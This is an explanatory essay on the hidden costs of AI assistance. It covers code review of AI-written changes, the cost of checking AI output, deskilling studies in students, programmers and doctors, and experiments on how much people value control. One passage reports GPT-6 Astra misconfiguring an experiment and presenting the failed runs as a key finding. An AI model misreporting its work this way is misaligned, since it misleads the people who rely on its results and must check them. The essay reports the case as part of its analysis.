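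If those shares apply to the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests without a written comment from a reviewer about quadrupled. Human reviews of AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge, after adjusting for the size of the change.

The company undid no larger a share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews it lost may not have been catching much, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be hard to maintain. The count of merged pull requests reflected the faster writing but not the change in reviewing.

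Something similar happens outside companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. When data like these show little effort spent on checking, the work may have been easy to check, or nobody may have checked it.

### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Reviewing is one of several jobs that people still have to do before anyone can use a program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The number of code changes developers saved rose by 40% with autocomplete, and the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan's summary, developers using AI produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Four app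 marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where 0 means that work requires the two in fixed proportions and high values mean that one can easily replace the other.

A standard formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let *A* be AI effort and *H* human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, and suppose they begin equally important:

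$$\text{output} = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. Different starting weights would give a different limit, but there would still be one.

The human work includes deciding what to build and coordinating with others, so the difference between 180% and 30% reflects more than checking. Each release may also contain more than before. Still, anyone who judged these tools by how quickly they produced code would have greatly overestimated the increase in software people received.

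### What makes work cheap to check

Checking takes little time when a short test can show whether the result is right. If the librarian asks for a table of monthly attendance in a new format, they can compare its total with the original. A programmer can run a set of existing tests in seconds, however long the code took to write. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. Savings of that size are possible only if people check code in far less time than it would take them to write it.

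Tests cover only what someone thought to test. A program can pass all of them and still be slow, confusing or hard to change. Writing good tests also takes time, and that time should count toward the total effort of using the assistant if the user would not otherwise have written them.

Now suppose the assistant summarises 200 letters from residents about Sunday opening. The librarian can quickly look up any letter it quotes. To find out whether the summary left out an important objection, they may have to read all 200, which is most of the work it was meant to save. They could read a random 20 instead, but if the assistant had misunderstood 5% of the letters, the sample would have about a 34% chance of including none of those.

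A choice such as the comparison year can be even harder to check, because there may be no correct answer. The librarian has to consider the alternatives, just as they would have done if they had made the choice themselves.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *S* be the time spent instructing the assistant, *V* the time to check its work, *q* the chance of a serious mistake, *R* the time to repair one, and *L* the time lost if nobody notices it. If a check finds every mistake, the average costs are:

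$$\text{with checking} = S + V + qR$$

$$\text{without checking} = S + qL$$

Suppose a task takes an hour to do alone. Instructing the assistant takes 10 minutes, a repair takes 30, and an unnoticed mistake loses five hours later on. The average cost in minutes is then:

| Chance of a mistake | 15-minute check | 45-minute check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37 | 67 | 130 |
| 10% | 28 | 58 | 40 |
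| 1% | 25.3 | 55.3 | 13 |

If checking takes 45 minutes, the assistant saves the user almost no time, even when it is right in 99% of cases. A more reliable assistant reduces the time spent on repairs, but a user who still checks everything spends just as long checking.

### Whether better models make checking unnecessary

In the last column of the table, where the chance of a mistake is 1%, not checking takes the least time, which supports the reply that users of good enough assistants can stop checking. But if an unnoticed mistake lost the user 100 hours instead of five, not checking would take 70 minutes on average, longer than doing the task alone. The user also needs to know that the chance is 1% for this kind of task, and usually finds out by checking a lot of earlier work.

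Some tasks already need little correction. Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, and it had to drop a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch now partly automates that step.

The other tasks went less well. The October test gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A person still had to find and fix each mistake. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that 65% of the work was done.

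In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models still did not meet the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to save effort by having a model check its own work.

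The remaining mistakes may also take longer to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 as good as human experts at many tasks and writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. A reader can catch a false date by looking it up, but needs to know the subject to notice that an argument leaves out the main consideration.

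One of Epoch's October tasks was to run a pilot experiment on several AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the write-up could have taken this for a real result. Finding the mistake meant checking the settings and the failed runs.

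## What happens to the user's own ability

Someone who had never run an experiment on an AI model might not have thought to check the settings behind GPT-6 Astra's result. People tend to learn such checks by running experiments themselves and having some go wrong, so an assistant that takes over the work removes those chances to learn. Measures of saved effort miss this loss because it appears only later, when the person does the task without the assistant.

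Deskilling is when people who already have a skill get worse at using it unaided because they relied on a tool. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after what can happen to beginners, who may never acquire the skill. Most of the experiments with students and programmers involve beginners at the skill being tested, even when they are experienced at other things. The evidence on deskilling comes mainly from doctors and pilots.

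### Losing practice and persistence

A student adding 1/6 and 3/4 without help has to notice that the denominators differ, find a common denominator, convert the fractions and add them to get 11/12. If an assistant supplies the answer, the student avoids the effort of these four steps but doesn't practise them. A student who gets stuck halfway and then works it out also learns that being stuck can be temporary, which is a reason to keep going next time.

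In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest two ways AI might make people give up sooner. An assistant that answers within seconds may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder. This could tempt them to ask again, which would strengthen the effect. People who rarely struggle through a problem may also never find out what they are capable of. The trials measured whether people gave up, but did not test either explanation.

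### Fractions and reading after the assistant has gone

The three trials involved 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people each tried 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly chose 191 of them to have an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other participants worked alone. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so the researchers treated pressing "skip" as giving up.

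| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The way the researchers excluded people may have produced much of the 17-point gap in the first trial. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI who could not do fractions could still solve enough problems by copying its answers. The researchers dropped 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but people who solve fewer than three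 of 12 fraction problems probably wouldn't solve many of the next three.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed the second trial to avoid it. Everyone did three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. This time they lost 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the last three problems so that both groups' screens changed in the same way. The gap between the groups shrank to 6 points, or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people. That gap was statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

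The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. After five questions with or without AI help, the group that had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Both differences were statistically significant. So there is fairly good evidence that people did a little worse after a few minutes of help, and more mixed evidence that they gave up more easily.

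In the second trial, participants with AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the people who never had AI.

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. If they didn't use the assistant, they were probably better at fractions to begin with, in some way that three easy problems did not reveal. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

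The fraction and reading trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after the assistant was removed. Some of the drop could come from irritation at losing a tool partway through, which would soon wear off. The losses could also build up over months of daily use. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Making help more expensive

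Another way to get around people's own choices is to vary how tempting the help is. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did this with 124 people solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues that fixed the order of six objects. Participants first solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without help, then solved more alone. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points for some participants and 0.18 for others.

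People asked for help an average of 6.7 times at the lower price and 3.3 times at the higher one. Everyone got faster with practice, but those with cheap help improved least. Between the first and last rounds, their speed rose by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. Wu and colleagues used a lenient test for these comparisons, and the differences in requests and improvement would not pass the usual standard. The firmest result is that people who had been offered cheap help were slower in the last round, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who never had help and 87 for those who had expensive help. All three groups were equally accurate by then.

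Wu and colleagues then looked at how long each person worked on a puzzle before asking for help. People who spent more of the time working alone improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with a 2.5% faster response in the last round. This may not be cause and effect, since more determined people may both wait longer and learn more. But it suggests that someone who thinks hard before asking loses less than someone who asks straight away, even if both save the same number of steps.

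People's speed with help was a misleading guide to how well they would do without it. When Wu and colleagues used speed in the middle round to predict speed in the last one, their predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who hadn't. An employer or teacher who sees only assisted work is likely to overestimate what people can do without help.

### A tutor that holds back the answer

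One large experiment had a result much like Shen and colleagues' example of a student who finishes the homework with a chatbot and then does poorly on the test. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave two versions of a GPT-4 maths tutor to classes in a trial involving nearly a thousand high-school students. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, with instructions to give students hints instead of answers.

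An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how the sessions worked. They took place at a school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Some classes practised with one of the two tutors and others with only their books and notes. Adding the estimated effect of each tutor to the average mark in the classes without AI gives these results:

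| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the classes without AI, GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks almost unchanged. Its safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but the higher practice marks did not lead to measurably more learning.

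Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. Both groups misjudged the tool's effect, as did the programmers in METR's first trial, who thought AI had saved them time when it had not.

When Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers conclude that students did badly in the exam mainly because they had used the tool as a crutch, rather than because they had learned its mistakes. Students who had used GPT Base did not lose significantly more marks on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it often reasoned wrongly. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both accuracy and whether it gave answers away, so the trial doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

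AI can also help people learn more than they would without help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which help written by ChatGPT led to a 17% learning gain in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students who used a chatbot built around their course to prepare for a discussion scored 14.9 out of 16 in that discussion, compared with 13.7 with their usual methods. They also did slightly better on a later retention test, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

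### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults also have to learn at work, often while trying to finish a task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half of the 52 had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to either task. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

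Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. But they rated the task as easier, so the AI would have looked beneficial if judged by how hard the task felt.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin point out that the people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Those errors slowed them down and would count against them on any measure of effort, but much of the learning probably came from dealing with them.

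Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
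| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The exact scores mean little because the groups were so small and people chose their own approach. But the table gives reason not to assume that effort always helps learning. The people who kept sending their code back for repairs spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least. A score based on time would rank simply pasting in the AI's code first, although the two people who had the AI write everything and then questioned it about the result spent only four and a half minutes longer.

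### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, they used it for some examinations and not others, and the study counted only the examinations done without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. If the doctors had become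 worse at finding adenomas, they were missing them in about one more patient in every 17.

The study has several weaknesses. It was a comparison of two periods, not a randomized trial, so anything else that changed between them could be responsible. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the criticisms that other doctors published:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
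- The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which also affects how many they find.
- Nineteen doctors is a small number.
- Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, as one might expect if the doctors had lost skill.

After the researchers adjusted for some differences between the periods, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later one. The decline is worth taking seriously, but one study of this kind can't establish whether AI caused it. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that the result needs confirmation.

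Mori also worked on a trial better suited to the question, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from 2021 to 2025 and followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Such polyps are easier to count than adenomas because they don't require a laboratory test.

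| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

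Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But most people who use assistants are closer to the Polish doctors, because they use AI on most days and only occasionally have to manage without it.

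The Norwegian trial may also have been a weak test of deskilling. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which took them about a year and a half, so ordinary improvement could have hidden any loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

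AI may even leave some trainees better than they would otherwise have been. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 solo examinations, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to search carefully. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors and they were not assigned at random, so the difference could easily come from one or two unusually good doctors.

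If the benefit is real, the form of the help may explain it. A box on the screen draws the trainee's attention to a spot, but the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, so the box is more like GPT Tutor's hints than GPT Base's answers. Wu and colleagues mention a chess study that found a similar difference between AI that recommends a move and AI that only shows players where to focus.

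### Which skills last

A skill that a tool has taken over may not disappear all at once. In 2014, Casner and colleagues studied how decades of automation had affected pilots' ability to fly without it. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the pilots had largely kept their manual skills but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

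This pattern complicates any plan to hand over the routine part of a job and keep people for emergencies. In an emergency, a pilot first has to understand what is wrong, which is the kind of skill that faded. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator has recommended that pilots limit their use of the autopilot so that they can still cope if it fails.

Shen and Tamkin's programmers showed a similar pattern, though they were learning a skill rather than losing one. They fell furthest behind in diagnosing errors and least behind in reading code. Both results suggest that testing someone on the basic steps of a job might miss the more important loss. The librarian who lets an assistant write every report will probably still be able to make a table, but may become less able to notice when its figures look wrong.

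### If the tool is always there

Many people would reply that losing a skill doesn't matter if the tool is always there, and they can point to calculators, which many expected to ruin arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The lower risk may be partly because healthier people find technology easier to use.

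The reply seems right for many chores. Someone who no longer remembers which folder a file is in loses nothing as long as the search works, and if it fails, they can look through the folders. It also doesn't matter much if the librarian forgets how to align the columns of a table. A person might still want to keep a skill because they enjoy it, but that is a separate reason.

When the tool is available only some of the time, the answer depends on the numbers. Let *G* be the improvement in results when people use the tool, *D* the drop when they have to work without it, and *a* the share of the work they do with it. Results are better overall if:

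$$aG > (1-a)D \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{D}{G + D}$$

In one randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If the Polish study was right and unaided detection falls by 6 points, patients as a whole would still be better off as long as doctors used AI in more than 29% of examinations. If doctors always used it, the drop wouldn't affect patients. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, so for doctors like them any drop would be a net loss.

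The formula treats every task without the tool as equally important, which makes the reply look better than it should. A tool is most likely to be missing when something else has also gone wrong, such as a power cut or a cyberattack. People can also lose a tool when their employer replaces software. Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

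Some skills are also needed for learning others. A phone can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. The calculator studies don't contradict this, because a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can also make that decision.

A more basic difficulty is that using the tool well may require the skill it replaces. A programmer who has to approve AI-written code needs to be able to read it and spot errors, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested these abilities, among others. If so, always having the tool available doesn't make up for losing the skill, because the programmer still has to catch the tool's mistakes.

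Radiologists show what can happen. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 of them rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell as follows:

| Experience | Usual share correct | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
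| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally good at the task itself but differed in how well they resisted bad advice, so experience seems to have helped the senior radiologists in a way that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. Even they were wrong more often than not when the advice was bad. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would get wrong, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful in a clinic, or they might be less careful because errors there are rare and they have less reason to expect one.

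Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to replace skill. Sánchez describes another trial in which all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of bad advice without eliminating it.

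However, supervision by the user is not always the right safeguard. Sánchez also reports on an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of healthy people, which met the standard its regulator had set in advance. Nobody at the clinic needs to be able to read the images, because the trial measured how often the system is wrong. Skilled users can also fail to notice that a tool is bad. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a system to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before an independent study found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time and had no way to count the cases it had missed.

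The reply therefore holds for a tool that has passed a proper test on the job in question, that people can count on having, and whose errors nobody expects the user to catch. The screening system comes close to meeting these conditions. A general assistant that drafts reports, writes code and gives advice usually doesn't, because no one has tested it on most of what people ask for and its makers generally tell users to check its work.

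A librarian with twenty years of experience could probably read an assistant's draft report on Sunday opening and notice that the building was closed for repairs during the comparison year. A new colleague who had an assistant write their first ten reports may never have had to choose a comparison year, and might not know to check it.

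## How much people want to stay in control

The librarian might still want to choose the comparison year even if an assistant could choose it equally well and the librarian would lose no skill by letting it. People may keep control of a task because they expect better results, since they often know things about their situation that an assistant doesn't. They may also value making the decision themselves, and want the recommendation on Sunday opening to be theirs even if someone else would have made the same one. Or they may find the activity itself worth doing, as many people do with cooking or writing.

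People want to stay in control for different reasons, and a better assistant only removes the concern about results. A librarian who keeps a decision because the assistant often gets it wrong can hand it over once the assistant improves. A librarian who wants to decide for herself will still want that however good the assistant becomes, and one who enjoys writing loses some of that enjoyment with every paragraph the assistant drafts.

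Watching people work rarely shows why they want to stay in control. When students worried about losing control to Codellaborator, for instance, they may have feared ending up with worse programs, or they may have disliked not planning the programs themselves. Economists and psychologists have tried to separate these motives with experiments in which the researchers know how well each person would do alone, or at least how well the person expects to do. They can then measure how much money people give up to stay in charge.

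### Paying to decide

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (2017), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot had 50 people repeatedly choose between two coloured shapes. In winning rounds, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In losing rounds, the right shape lost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. Participants first played 120 rounds alone and tried to discover what made a shape right, but the outcomes were random. Everyone was right half of the time, so choosing alone was worth an average of £5 in each winning round and −£5 in each losing round.

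Participants could then hand each choice to an algorithm. The screen showed how often the algorithm was right and its fee. In a winning round, an algorithm that was always right and cost £2 was worth £8. Someone who cared only about money would have delegated in the half of rounds where the algorithm was worth more than choosing alone. Participants delegated in only 29% of rounds. They kept the choice in nearly half of the rounds where delegating would have paid better, but delegated in only 5% of those where choosing alone paid better.

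To measure how much people valued control, the researchers estimated how much an algorithm had to be worth before a person would use it half of the time, then subtracted what the person could expect from choosing alone. Some of the difference could be overconfidence, because participants believed on average that they picked the right shape 57% of the time, when the true rate was 50%. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using each person's own estimate.

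| | Winning rounds | Losing rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of choosing alone | £5.00 | −£5.00 |
| Value at which people used the algorithm half of the time | £8.15 | −£0.82 |
| Price of control | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Price of control, allowing for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

In the winning rounds, the average participant would have been as willing to use a free algorithm as to make what was in effect a coin toss themselves only if the algorithm was right about 82% of the time. The calculation also allowed for people's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with separate gambles.

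The researchers hid the results while people were deciding whether to delegate, so nobody could have kept choosing for themselves in order to learn a rule. But they asked participants only once, at the end, how often they thought they were right. That one estimate doesn't show whether someone had a hunch about a particular pair of shapes, and people may have kept the choices they had hunches about.

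Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money, because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were about right on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since someone can know roughly how many mistakes they made without knowing which choices were mistakes.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. To earn the most, given their own estimates of the chances, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to stay in control.

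In a 2012 draft of the paper, Owens and colleagues explain that participants estimated the chances before they knew about the bets, so they couldn't adjust their estimates to justify betting on themselves. When they bet, they saw the two estimates but not the questions. Someone who had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 55% would give up 5% of the $20 prize, or $1, by betting on herself.

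The draft also shows how much people differ. By the researchers' stricter method, 45 of the 69 people whose bets followed a consistent rule paid nothing for control, 18 paid about $3 on average, and six paid to avoid it. Even among the 45, most of those who ever faced equal chances bet on themselves every time they did. An assistant built for the average price of control would therefore suit few of these people.

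Another explanation is that people know less about a stranger's abilities than their own and dislike the uncertainty. The researchers gave some participants extra information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many people had previously answered the question correctly. The average price per person did not fall. But across all bets in that group, participants bet on themselves hardly more often than their estimates justified, partly because a few people repeatedly bet on their partner. So uncertainty may still explain some of the preference.

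*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a different design and also found that people value the right to decide beyond the results it brings. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention another experiment in which people kept authority even though it lost them money. Its researchers suggested that people dislike being overruled, which is also a risk when an assistant makes choices for its user.

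These experiments are good evidence that many people value control for itself, but weaker evidence of how much work they would do to keep it. In the experiments with shapes and quizzes, control cost money but took hardly any effort. Choosing a shape took a moment, and everyone had to answer their own quiz questions whichever way they bet. With an assistant, keeping a decision might take an hour of reading, and someone who would pay £2.50 to choose a shape might not spend that hour.

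### A small say in a forecast

Control can also improve results by making people more willing to accept help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and most had to choose beforehand whether it would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. They knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only some participants could change the model's forecasts.

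| Changes people could make to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |

Everyone typed in 20 forecasts whether or not they chose to use the model, so people were not using it to save themselves work. Those who could change the model's forecasts were more accurate on average, because more of them used the model.

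The hope of correcting mistakes doesn't explain this well. A change of two percentiles can do little for a forecast that is wrong by 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten. Those limited to two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care much less about how much they have. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

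This is encouraging for a designer whose assistant is better than its users at some job, because giving people a little control may be enough to persuade them to use it. But it also means a feeling of control is easy to produce. An assistant could let the librarian adjust how strongly the report words its recommendation while deciding by itself what to recommend. If people are as insensitive to the amount of control as they were in the forecasting task, the librarian might be satisfied with that.

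### When the effort is part of the point

Effort-saving measures assume that people want to avoid effort, which is often right. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people tend to avoid mentally demanding tasks. But *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that people also value effort. Working for a result can make it more rewarding, and the work can be rewarding in itself. The paper's example is mountain climbing, which people choose partly because it is hard. A helicopter would save a climber nearly every step to the summit, so it would score close to 100% on a count of saved actions, even though it would take away part of the reason for climbing.

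It is less clear how often people feel this way about mental work. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* describes a number-sorting task in which a quarter of the participants chose to make an effort even when it earned them nothing extra. Some said they found the sorting interesting, which suggests that they thought it worth doing. Others gave different reasons, saying they didn't want to sit waiting for the next round or were afraid of getting out of practice.

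*The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that people overall strongly preferred the easier of two tasks. Some people sometimes chose the harder one, especially when they could expect a larger reward. How much the harder task slowed a person down helped predict these choices, so some people who seem to like effort may find the task easier than others do.

Laboratory tasks like these are deliberately dull, so they probably understate how much people enjoy effort in activities they have chosen. Some of Fern and colleagues' players liked taking a less efficient path through the rooms, and many people build in Minecraft because they enjoy building. People can also enjoy only part of an activity. The librarian might enjoy working out the case for Sunday opening but dread making the tables.

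### Robot arms and office work

People who can't easily feed themselves or reach for a cup have a stronger reason than most to want effort saved, but they don't always prefer the robot that does the most. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020) studied what people with mobility impairments wanted from a robot that feeds its user. Participants did not prefer a partially autonomous robot to one that left more decisions to them. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim and colleagues, 2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm to reach for objects. The automatic mode took less effort, but users were more satisfied with manual control.

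A measure of effort saved would have ranked the automatic arm first. But neither study shows that people valued control for its own sake. Having no clear preference between two feeding robots isn't the same as preferring the less autonomous one. People may also have doubted that a robot could bring food to their mouth safely, and a more reliable robot could change their minds. But someone who wants to choose when to take the next bite during a conversation would still want that choice even if the robot were perfect.

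Workers also want to hand over some tasks and keep others. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about their tasks. Workers favoured automating 46% of the 844 tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI.

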